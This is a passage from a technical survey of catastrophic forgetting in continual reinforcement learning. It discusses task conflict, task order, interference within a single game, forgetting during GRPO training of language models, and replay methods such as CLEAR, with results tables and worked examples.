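Their remedy, called OWL, has a separate head for each task, an EWC penalty on the shared layers, and a replay buffer that it empties at each task switch. At test time, OWL tries different heads without receiving the task label and favours those whose value estimates best match the rewards it receives. The table gives scores on five small mazes that can look identical from the starting position.

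| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| One head, replay from all tasks | 0.01 |
| OWL, choosing its own head | 0.59 |
| OWL, with the correct label | 0.85 |
| OWL, with the correct label but no EWC penalty | 0.45 |
| Separate head and separate replay buffer for every task | 0.99 |

The fourth row helps to separate ordinary forgetting from the problem of having to give one answer for all five mazes. The agents in that row knew which maze they were in and had a head for each, which removed the second problem. They still scored 0.40 less than agents with the EWC penalty, probably because they forgot earlier mazes when later training changed the shared layers.

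The usual score would also count the loss caused by the conflict as forgetting. In the left-or-right example, an agent that learns each task perfectly in turn falls from 1 to 0 on task 1, the largest possible drop. Mixing the tasks helped the parking agents, but it wouldn't help here, because the agent trained in sequence averages 0.5 across the two tasks and so does the best unlabelled agent trained on both together. Training in sequence determined which task the agent failed but didn't lower its average.

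It therefore seems better to report such a loss as a conflict between tasks, and to count as catastrophic forgetting only what the agent loses relative to joint training with the same information. Joint training is an imperfect baseline, however. On Continual World, an agent trained on all the tasks at once reached 0.51, or 0.65 with normalised rewards, while PackNet reached 0.80 by learning them in sequence. Conflict and forgetting can also occur together, since Kessler and colleagues note that training towards an opposing goal can cause forgetting. If an agent is given the task label afterwards and still has to relearn task 1 from scratch, its weights have probably lost the skill as well.

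### Similarity in image classifiers and on graphs

Input similarity alone is not enough to predict forgetting, because tasks that look identical can conflict completely or, if they really are identical, not at all. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that similarity had opposite effects in two experiments with image classifiers. In one, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less if the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the other, the network first learned two animals and two objects together, and then trained on a new pair of one kind. It forgot more about the original categories of that kind.

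They explain both results with a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. One training step changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the new examples x′. Θ(x, x′) measures how far the two inputs activate the same features, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is the slope of the loss for the new example. If the features don't overlap, the old output stays the same. If the network already gets the new examples right, the slope is close to zero and again little changes. Forgetting requires both overlap and error, so it tends to be worst at intermediate similarity.

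The toy model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ behaves the same way. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with weights (1, 0), and must also output 1 for a new input of the same length whose overlap with the old one is c. Its initial output for the new input is c, so its error is 1 − c. Training on the new input until the error is zero changes the old output by c(1 − c). This change is 0 when c is 0 or 1, 0.09 when c is 0.1 or 0.9, and peaks at 0.25 when c is 0.5.

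In the first image experiment, training did not require the network to represent animals and objects differently, so every second task overlapped with the first, and the less similar one caused more forgetting. In the second experiment, the network had learned to separate animals from objects, so training on a dissimilar second task hardly affected the old features. Ramasesh and colleagues also blended the images and labels of two tasks in varying proportions and found that forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

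In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023, which appeared online in 2026), Graham looked for a similar relationship. The agent had to cross a graph from the westernmost node to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. It used Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. After 2,500 episodes on one graph, it trained for another 2,500 on an altered version and was then tested on the original. Graham ran 100 trials for each of three graph sizes, with ten degrees of alteration.

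Similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for both the most similar and the most different graphs, roughly the opposite of the pattern in classifiers. The largest size showed no visible trend. Some levels of similarity had too few pairs to give reliable averages.

The measurements may also have hidden a real effect. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute change in path length, so an agent that improved from 900 steps to 400 scored the same as one that worsened from 400 to 900. Random variation therefore always adds to the score, and there was probably a lot of it because the agent chose its actions partly at random during the test. With the thesis's settings and fully learned values, an agent 30 steps from the goal would be only about 9% more likely to step towards it than away from it. The similarity measure was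 also indirect, because it compared the positions of nodes and the areas of the regions between them, while only the connections mattered to the agent.

A table makes one cause of forgetting easy to isolate, because each pair of state and action has its own entry, which changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. Old values can be lost only where both graphs use the same entries, as in the conflicts that Kessler and colleagues describe. But a table has no shared features through which training in one state could alter the values of others. The explanation for classifiers depends on such features, so Graham's result doesn't contradict it or show whether it holds for deep reinforcement learning.

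### The order and number of tasks

Even sequences drawn from the same collection can give different results. On one of the three random Meta-World sequences that Sun and colleagues used, forgetting was 0.80 for Reset and 0.48 for Finetune. The averages over all three were 0.71 and 0.43, so the other two sequences averaged about 0.67 and 0.40. The tasks and their order may both have contributed to the difference.

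*Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that task order can greatly affect how well methods work. Wołczyk and colleagues found that their main findings held with a different order and with a sequence of 30 tasks. This supports their comparison of methods, but doesn't show that each task is forgotten equally in every position.

In COOM, fine-tuning lost 0.75 on Pitfall, which came first, and only 0.20 on Run and Gun, which came seventh of eight. Pitfall may be harder to remember, or it may have lost more because more training followed it. Position can't be the whole explanation, since Floor is Lava, in fourth place, lost nothing while the next task lost 0.62. Tomilin and colleagues didn't vary the order because that would have taken too many extra runs, so their results can't separate the two causes.

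COOM shows the effect of sequence length more clearly because its four-task sequences are the second halves of its eight-task ones. When all tasks had the same goal, fine-tuning's average performance was 0.59 after four tasks and 0.45 after eight, but on the four tasks that the sequences share, it scored 0.72 after the longer one. Learning the first four tasks had probably helped with the last four, and the overall average fell because the agent had forgotten the first four.

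Newer benchmarks make longer sequences practical. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, includes a sequence of 100 tasks whose 10 billion steps took about four hours on one graphics processor. Performance declined gradually as the number of tasks grew. On sequences of 20 tasks, harder settings increased forgetting with Online EWC but reduced it with ordinary EWC, so a method can appear to cope better with difficulty if forgetting is the only measure. Ordinary EWC also had lower forward transfer at every difficulty level, which suggests that it learned new tasks less readily.

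*CRoSS* creates many related tasks by changing the appearance or structure of a few basic ones, such as following a line or pushing an object with a wheeled robot. In its arm-reaching tasks, the agent controls either the position of the hand, as in Continual World, or the joint angles, so researchers can change the type of control while keeping the aim of the task the same.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that many benchmarks still arrange tasks in a predefined sequence. It contrasts these with a collection of internet photographs from 2004 to 2014, ordered by upload date, in which the appearance of things changes gradually. This is closer to how conditions often change outside a benchmark, but a classifier's predictions don't affect which photographs it sees next.

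### Steps per task and the choice of settings

Longer training on an early task gives an agent more skill to lose, and the agent has more opportunity to lose that skill when it also trains longer on later tasks. Continual World allows a million steps per task, COOM 200,000, and CORA 50 million frames per visit to an Atari game. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a step takes more computation in some environments than in others and the agents learn at different speeds.

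The length of each visit to a task may also affect whether a study finds a loss of plasticity. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent on a sequence of four Doom tasks, repeated ten times with 100,000 steps per visit, and it kept reaching its earlier peak scores. Rainbow had deteriorated when it cycled through Atari games with 20 million frames per visit. At four frames per step, each Doom visit was a fiftieth as long. The learning algorithm and the games also differed, so visit length is only one possible explanation.

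Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, can matter as much as the choice of method. Wołczyk and colleagues tried eight strengths for the EWC penalty, from 0.01 to 100,000, and kept 10,000 because it gave the best final average performance. A strength of zero would have turned EWC into plain fine-tuning, which forgot nearly everything. For another method, Variational Continual Learning, the originally recommended strength was one divided by the number of training samples, or one millionth here. The agent failed to keep its old skills with that setting, but forgetting was 0.01 with a strength of 1 and no penalty during the first task.

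The settings of the underlying learning algorithm were chosen on CW20 itself, using plain fine-tuning and the average score at the end of each task. This favours fast learning and ignores later forgetting. The penalty strengths, however, were chosen after the results at the end of the sequence were known. An agent in use would meet its tasks only once and couldn't go back to try seven other strengths, so it might forget more, or learn less, than it does on the benchmark.

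Even results on Continual World may not be comparable, because studies have used different versions of its Meta-World tasks. The original study used the first version, which had faults in the reward function. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) used the corrected second version, where the agent receives 39 numbers as input instead of 12.

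## Why the data change even when the environment does not

When researchers train a network on a sequence of tasks, they decide when the data change. A reinforcement-learning agent's data also change while it trains on a single, fixed task, so it can forget one part of the task while learning another.

### Three sources of change

The most obvious change occurs when the experimenter ends one task and starts the next. This also happens in supervised learning, as when McCloskey and Cohen replaced sums involving a one with sums involving a two.

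A second source of change is the agent's own policy, because the agent collects data only from the states its actions lead to. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy keeps the agent close to its starting state, and the agent meets more distant states only as it improves. The agent can also stop visiting states, as the corridor agent did with square A.

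The learning targets are a third source of change. The correct values change with the policy, and temporal-difference targets can change even when the policy does not, because they depend on the agent's own estimates. In ordinary supervised learning on a sequence of tasks, the network's outputs affect neither the next examples nor their labels, so only the experimenter's switches between tasks have a direct counterpart.

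Igl and colleagues imitated the other two sources in a supervised experiment. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for 2,500 passes through the data, and altered the data in one of three ways during the first 1,000. One classifier started with a small part of the dataset and gradually received the rest, as an agent gradually meets new states. The other two started with some wrong labels, imitating errors in an agent's value estimates, and the researchers corrected these a few at a time. All three then trained on the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500 passes. They ended with almost the same accuracy on the training images as a classifier that had correct data throughout, but their accuracy on new images was lower and didn't recover. This is a loss of generalisation and not forgetting, but it shows that a temporary change in the data can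 permanently reduce a network's performance.

### Interference within a single Atari game

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh et al., 2020) tested whether learning one part of a game can worsen an agent's play in another. The first experiments used Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. A Rainbow agent with an added reward for exploration quickly reached 6,600 points and then stopped improving.

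The researchers then launched a second agent that started every episode at the point where the first had got stuck. They called this the Memento experiment. The second agent began as a copy of the first, but its weights were trained separately, so nothing it learned about the later rooms could damage the first agent's play in the earlier ones. It reliably got past the plateau and reached a maximum of 14,500 points. An agent that started from the same point with random weights also got past the plateau.

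The first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so a failure to explore doesn't explain why the agent got stuck. Training it longer or doubling its network's capacity didn't get it past 6,600 points.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the whole Atari collection. For each game, they took a recorded episode from the trained agent's buffer and started the second agent from the first state with that episode's highest score. The median improvement was 25% for Rainbow, with gains in 75% of games, and 17% for DQN. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long improved its median score by only 3.3%. Doubling its network's capacity gave a 7.4% improvement according to the paper's main text, but no median improvement according to an appendix. When the second agent had to start from several different states, the median gain was 11.9%, though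 more games improved.

The one difference these controls leave is that the second agent spends all its time beyond the plateau, without first having to survive the earlier part of the game. Fedus and colleagues note the similarity to Go-Explore, a method that makes progress in hard games by returning the agent to the edge of what it has explored. Some of the 25% may therefore come from practicing in a more useful part of the game and not from the absence of interference.

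A second test measured interference more directly. The researchers divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and measured how the temporal-difference error changed in the others. They kept the target network fixed so that the targets couldn't change. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the error in all of them. The same was true in Qbert, except that the error in the opening segment usually increased. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the error in the other four. Breakout also showed strong interference, especially from later segments to earlier ones. The two tests agree on all four games, since the Memento agent had made progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but little in Pong and Qbert.

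The data shifted between segments as well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the Rainbow agent trained almost entirely on the opening segment at first, then on a mixture, and then mostly on the last segment it had discovered. With longer training, the emphasis alternated between segments, so the agent was in effect training on a sequence of tasks that nobody had designed. Rainbow contributes to these shifts by replaying transitions with large errors more often, but Fedus and colleagues say that uniform sampling can also produce them, because an agent collects a lot of experience wherever it is still exploring.

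### Skills lost in states the agent doesn't reach

An agent can also lose a skill before it has a chance to use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it reaches only after learning to handle the close ones. If a pre-trained agent is already good at the far states, fine-tuning on the close ones can destroy that skill before the agent gets there.

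Their largest experiment used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The pre-trained network had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. It was an imperfect copy and rarely left the first level of the dungeon, so it collected almost no data from deeper levels during fine-tuning. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games for each training run, except for the pre-trained network, whose score comes from earlier work.

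| Agent | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, no further training | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

With plain fine-tuning, the agent lost nearly 90% of its original score and ended up slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both penalise the KL divergence between the pre-trained policy and the current one, but behavioural cloning uses stored states from the expert's games and kickstarting uses the states that the agent now visits. The researchers also switched off a bonus for random actions when they used these protective methods, so the penalty may not account for all of the difference from plain fine-tuning.

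To measure skills in the far states, they loaded saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached a deeper level. One such level was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward. The plain fine-tuned agent forgot how to solve it. Kickstarting also struggled to preserve the skill because the agent's early games never reached Sokoban, whereas behavioural cloning kept rehearsing it. Kickstarting still produced the best overall score, so an agent can lose a useful skill while improving at the game overall.

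A test with a simulated robot arm was better controlled. The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pre-trained agent could already do the last two. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing around the wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and overall it learned no faster than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the pre-trained agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

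The experimenters' switch from pre-training to fine-tuning could itself have caused the loss. To check, Wołczyk and colleagues put the two familiar stages first. The agent then practised them from the beginning, forgot nothing, and did as well with plain fine-tuning as with the protective methods. Both versions included the switch, so the loss depended on whether the agent could still reach the states where it needed its old skills. Adding unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones also reduced forward transfer to the peg task, from 0.28 with one to 0.03 with four. With behavioural cloning, transfer was at least 0.92 in every case.

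Training an agent in one place can undo a skill it needs in another. Suppose an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^−(wo + b)). At first, w and b have been trained only on the way back, so the agent tends to go left. A policy-gradient update that favours stepping right on the way out changes w in proportion to −c and b in proportion to 1. The sum wo + b then rises by 1 + c² units on the way out and by 1 − c² units on the way back. If c is 0.1, the rises are 1.01 and 0.99, so the agent unlearns the return journey almost as fast as it learns the outward one, whereas if c is 1, the update does not affect the return journey.

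In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small and when the apple was further away. When the apple was far away, the agent rarely reached the return journey early in training, so it had little chance to correct the damage.

### Why a lost behaviour is hard to recover

A reinforcement learner that has forgotten a behaviour has no label to correct it, so it must produce the behaviour again before it can be rewarded for it. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) write in *Ray Interference* that "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data".

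They worked out the consequences for an agent that faces two situations equally often, each with a different correct action. The agent has separate weights for the two situations and one shared weight that favours one action over the other, so learning in one situation interferes with the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in each, then under small REINFORCE updates p₁ changes at a rate proportional to

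2[p₁(1 − p₁)]² − p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)

The first term is the effect of practice in situation 1, and the second is the interference from situation 2. If p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.5, p₁ changes at a rate of 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063 and p₂ at a rate of 0.125 − 0.0225 = 0.1025. The agent gets worse in situation 1, where it already does badly, and improves in situation 2, where it does fairly well, although neither the environment nor the mix of situations has changed.

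With supervised updates on the correct actions, the rate for p₁ becomes

p₁(1 − p₁) [2(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂)]

For the same probabilities, this is 0.117, and the rate for p₂ is 0.025. Both skills now improve, the weaker one faster. The two gradients conflict in direction as much as before, but their sizes have changed. A supervised update is larger when the correct action is less likely. The average REINFORCE update equals the supervised update multiplied by p, the probability of the correct action, because the agent learns only from attempts where it acts correctly. If p falls to 0.01, the REINFORCE update is a hundredth of the supervised one.

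The result is a long plateau, in which the agent has mastered one situation and makes almost no progress on the other. In simulations by Schaul and colleagues, about one in five runs passed through a very flat plateau. These plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the agent chose actions uniformly at random. They therefore required both interference and self-generated data.

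### The same successful answers in two orders

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own data. The prompt is the starting state, and the model's answer is the sequence of actions. Researchers usually draw prompts at random from a fixed set. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) show in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the kind of forgetting seen in task sequences can occur even with this sampling.

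With GRPO, a model learns from a prompt only if some of its sampled answers score better than others. If answers are simply right or wrong and the model gets a prompt right with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The prompts that contribute to learning therefore change as the model changes, and so do the answers it learns from.

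To separate learning from forgetting, Shen and colleagues track the model's success rate on each prompt over training and define two averages across prompts:

attained gain = best success rate so far − initial success rate

unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − current success rate

The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose the model's success rate on one prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.6, while on another it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The attained gains are 0.7 and 0, and the unrecovered losses are 0.3 and 0.2. On average the model has gained 0.35 and lost 0.25, but its overall success rate rises by only 0.10. Unrecovered loss is the best-score measure of forgetting applied to each prompt separately, and it includes the loss of abilities that the model had before reinforcement learning began.

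Shen and colleagues then tested whether the order of the data was enough to cause forgetting. They ran GRPO, saved the correct answers that had contributed to learning, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of two copies of the original model. One copy trained on the answers in the order GRPO had generated them, and the other trained on them in random order. Both made a single pass through the data with the same settings.

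The models had 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming. Each table cell gives the result for the original order, then the shuffled order, in percentage points. The last column is the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task and model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
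|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5 3B | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
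| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. The difference was largest for Llama on coding, where unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. But the original order also gave higher attained gains in every setting, enough in two of them, both with Qwen2.5 3B, to produce better final accuracy. The order in which reinforcement learning produces its data therefore seems to increase both learning and forgetting.

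Progress was also less steady in the original order. For Llama on coding, 31% of problems improved without any detectable setback, compared with 47% in the shuffled order.

Noise biases unrecovered loss upwards, as it does other best-score measures. Shen and colleagues describe how to correct for this by picking the best checkpoint with half of the sampled answers and scoring it with the other half. But the bias affects both orders, so it is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap between them.

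Another possible explanation is that, in the original order, problems drop out of training once the model has mastered them, since GRPO no longer learns from prompts the model always gets right. The researchers repeated the experiment with the correct answers to those prompts included, and the results hardly changed. Unrecovered loss for Llama on coding was 12.5 in the original order and 4.1 in the shuffled order.

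Neither model in the experiment generated its own data, so the feedback that Schaul and colleagues describe was absent. Both kept receiving correct answers regardless of what they had forgotten. Even so, unrecovered loss when training followed the original order (4.7 to 12.4 points) was similar to that under GRPO in the same six settings (5.7 to 9.6 points), although the two kinds of training used different learning rates and batch sizes.

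In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in a model that answers questions about images. When they rechecked problems for which every sampled answer had been correct, the model gave at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%). Chance could account for much of this. With eight answers per problem, the study's usual number, a model with a constant success rate of 97% would make at least one mistake in 22% of checks.

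Their controlled comparison is more convincing. Starting from the same saved model, they returned to the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind the one that reviewed them immediately. GRPO gets no learning signal from a mastered problem, so updates on other problems can make the model worse at it without anything correcting the decline. The signal returns if the model starts to get the problem wrong occasionally, which lets it relearn the problem, but disappears again if the model stops getting it right at all.

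### What replay changed

A model can learn from a stored correct answer even when it can no longer produce one. Shen and colleagues first added replay to supervised training in the original order, pairing each batch with an equally large batch of earlier answers. Unrecovered loss fell in all six settings, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, and the models solved more problems in 64 attempts. Final accuracy rose in only three of them. Replay also doubled the number of examples in each update, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional training.

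The next experiment added replay to GRPO itself. At each step, the model also trained to reproduce some of its earlier correct answers, prioritizing prompts on which it had recently done badly. Across eight settings, replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven, improved final accuracy in seven, and increased the number of problems solved in 64 attempts in all eight. With the largest model tested, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points. Attained gain also fell, from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

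These scores come from problems outside the training set, so part of the loss could be a failure to generalise. On the training problems themselves, the researchers still found substantial unrecovered loss in mathematics, but little in coding.

They also tried to restore the missing signal without storing any answers. They compared each new answer's reward with the model's average past reward on that prompt, so a group of wrong answers could still produce an update, although that update discouraged the wrong answers without showing the model the right one. On coding, accuracy was better than with ordinary GRPO, but the model forgot considerably more than with replay.

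Replay made the biggest difference on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The original model had an average success rate of 0.4%, though it solved 22.4% of the puzzles at least once in 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps and finished at 31.8%, while GRPO with replay reached 58.6%. Without replay, the share of training prompts that produced any learning signal fell rapidly to zero.

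Unrecovered loss barely reflected the problem, at only 0.2 points without replay and 1.7 with it. The model trained without replay solved 31.8% of the puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so it got almost every puzzle either always right or always wrong. If a model's success rate on a puzzle falls from 1 in 64 to zero, unrecovered loss for that puzzle is only 1.6 points, but the model no longer produces the occasional correct answer from which it could have learned to solve the puzzle more often.

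## Replay buffers and the gap between on-policy and off-policy agents

Off-policy agents already store past experience, so they get some of the benefit of replay even without a method for preventing forgetting. When the task changes, the buffer still contains data from the old task, so the agent trains on random batches from both tasks while acting only in the new one. An on-policy agent such as PPO has no replay buffer, so it trains only on the current task. Comparing the two kinds of algorithm on a task sequence therefore also compares the data they learn from.

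### What a million-step buffer contains

Suppose an agent trains on four tasks for 500,000 steps each, and its buffer is a queue that holds the latest million steps. The table shows what the buffer contains at different times.

| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 750,000 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,250,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
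| 1,500,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The buffer fills up at step 1,000,000 and then starts to overwrite the data from task 1, the last of which disappear at step 1,500,000. While the agent acts in task 2, task 1's share of the buffer falls from 100% to 50% and averages 69%, so most of the examples the agent trains on in this period still come from task 1.

### The parking study

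Nolle and colleagues used these numbers in their parking experiment. They compared PPO with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of a million steps, and with Drama. Drama learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, and trains a PPO agent on experience simulated by that model. They ran PPO and SAC five times each and Drama three times.

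The agents trained first on perpendicular parking, then on diagonal spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally on parallel parking. Drama and PPO quickly lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces after the first switch. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million, halfway through the third task, when data from perpendicular parking still made up a quarter of its buffer. Nolle and colleagues attribute the delay to the buffer, which is consistent with the timing.

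They also trained the agents in the reverse order. PPO and Drama again forgot after switches, while SAC maintained its performance as long as enough old data remained. But all three did worse on diagonal and perpendicular parking than when they had started with perpendicular spaces. Parallel parking was difficult from the start, partly because a car that had parked facing the wrong way had to turn 180° to get the full reward. The researchers suggest that learning parallel parking first biased the agents against the later tasks, which would be a failure to learn rather than forgetting.

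All three kinds of agent did nearly as well as single-task agents when they trained on a random mixture of the four tasks. The researchers take this as evidence that a large enough buffer would preserve every skill. The evidence is indirect because these agents kept collecting fresh data from every task, while a buffer contains only data collected by earlier policies.

PPO's backward transfer in the original order was −0.904. Success rates range from 0 to 1, so PPO must have averaged at least 0.904 on the first three tasks just after training, then lost nearly all of it. With the best EWC setting, backward transfer was −0.764. Making the penalty ten times as strong gave −0.820 and halved forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031.

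The paper gives these scores only for PPO. A score for SAC would depend heavily on the length of the task sequence. At the end of the fourth task, SAC's buffer still contains all its data from 50° parking, so any success there would count as retention. With several more tasks, SAC might forget as much as PPO.

Nolle and colleagues conclude that off-policy algorithms appear more robust because of replay, but they didn't vary the size of the buffer. A 100,000-step buffer would hold no perpendicular data by step 600,000, so if their explanation is right, SAC with that buffer should fail soon after the first switch. Continual World provides some evidence for this, because Wołczyk and colleagues also used SAC but emptied its buffer at every switch. With plain fine-tuning, the agent forgot nearly everything, so off-policy learning did not protect old skills by itself.

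### Learning from an old policy's data

Adding a replay buffer to PPO is complicated because the stored actions came from older policies. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each stored action's contribution by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that collected the data.

Suppose the old policy stepped forward half the time and the new one does so 90% of the time. A stored forward step gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a backward step gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Over several steps the weights multiply, so a run of ten forward steps has a weight of about 357. On average, the old policy produced such a run only once in 1,024 attempts, yet these runs account for 35% of the total weight. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the batch includes one.

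V-trace, a widely used correction, limits this noise by capping the weights, usually at 1, but the cap introduces a bias. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) illustrates the bias with two opposite policies. Suppose the old policy turned left 10% of the time and the new one turns left 90% of the time. For each action, V-trace effectively uses the smaller of the two policies' probabilities. This is 0.1 for both left and right, so V-trace evaluates a policy that chooses them equally often. If left is worth 10 and right is worth 0, the new policy's value is 9, but V-trace estimates 5, however much data the buffer contains.

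Schmitt and colleagues show that mixing enough fresh data with replayed data reduces the bias. In their experiments on 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, agents that learned entirely from replay did much worse than agents that also used fresh data. One new step for every seven replayed ones was enough for stable learning, and agents trained on this mix needed less experience than agents without replay. In language models, Shen and colleagues avoided importance weights by using a supervised update on stored correct answers.

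### CLEAR

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, used a similar mixture to prevent forgetting. Their method, CLEAR, normally trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience and uses V-trace to correct for the older policies. It also stores the network's earlier outputs and adds two penalties on replayed states:

policy penalty = KL(μ ‖ π)

value penalty = (V_now − V_stored)²

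The first keeps the current policy close to the one that collected the data, and the second does the same for the value estimates. With the KL divergence in this direction, the current policy can't rule out an action the old one might have taken. Keeping the policies close also makes the importance weights less extreme.

The main experiment cycled through three tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments, with three runs per method. The scores below are average rewards over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as retention.

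| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, without replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In sequence, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

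CLEAR's score on every task was at least 91% of the separate networks' score, compared with 55% to 62% for training without replay. Most of the improvement remained without the penalties, so it came mainly from the stored data. Fresh data mattered most for learning new tasks. CLEAR learned a fourth task equally well wherever it was inserted in the sequence. A version that used only replay learned the task less well at later points, when its data made up a smaller share of the buffer.

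CLEAR doesn't have to store all past experience. It uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of that experience instead of only the most recent part. On a sequence of 900 million frames, Rolnick and colleagues found little difference between buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames. A buffer of 5 million frames led to slightly more forgetting, perhaps because the network overfitted to the few examples in it.

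On the Atari sequence that Schwarz and colleagues designed, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress and much better than EWC, without receiving a signal when the game changed. But CLEAR's buffer normally holds up to half of all training frames, while the other two methods store no old frames for rehearsal. The result shows that policy-gradient agents can use replay to retain skills, but not which method works best with a given amount of memory.

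### World models with replay

World models seem well suited to replay, because an environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. Kessler and colleagues tested this with DreamerV2, which trains its world model on stored experience and its policy on simulated experience. On their three grid worlds, DreamerV2 reached a final performance of 0.72, compared with 0.03 for CLEAR with a buffer of the same size. With ten times as much training, CLEAR reached 0.64 and had no measurable forgetting.

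DreamerV2's low forgetting in that experiment is less impressive given the size of its replay buffer, which held 2 million of the sequence's 2.25 million steps and so discarded only the first 250,000 steps of the first task. A harder MiniHack sequence had four tasks of a million steps each and a buffer of one million steps. A first-in, first-out buffer of that size contains only the latest task by the end of each one, and DreamerV2 forgot earlier tasks. Reservoir sampling consistently reduced the forgetting.

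Reservoir sampling also has limits. When one task lasted 400,000 steps and the next 2.4 million, a buffer of 400,000 steps failed to preserve the first skill. A uniform sample would have contained only about 57,000 steps from the first task. On eight MiniHack tasks, larger buffers reduced forgetting and raised average performance, but forward transfer fell and the agents failed to learn the hardest tasks. Old data can also be harmful if the tasks conflict. When researchers moved the goal in an otherwise unchanged environment, all but one run only ever solved one of the two versions.

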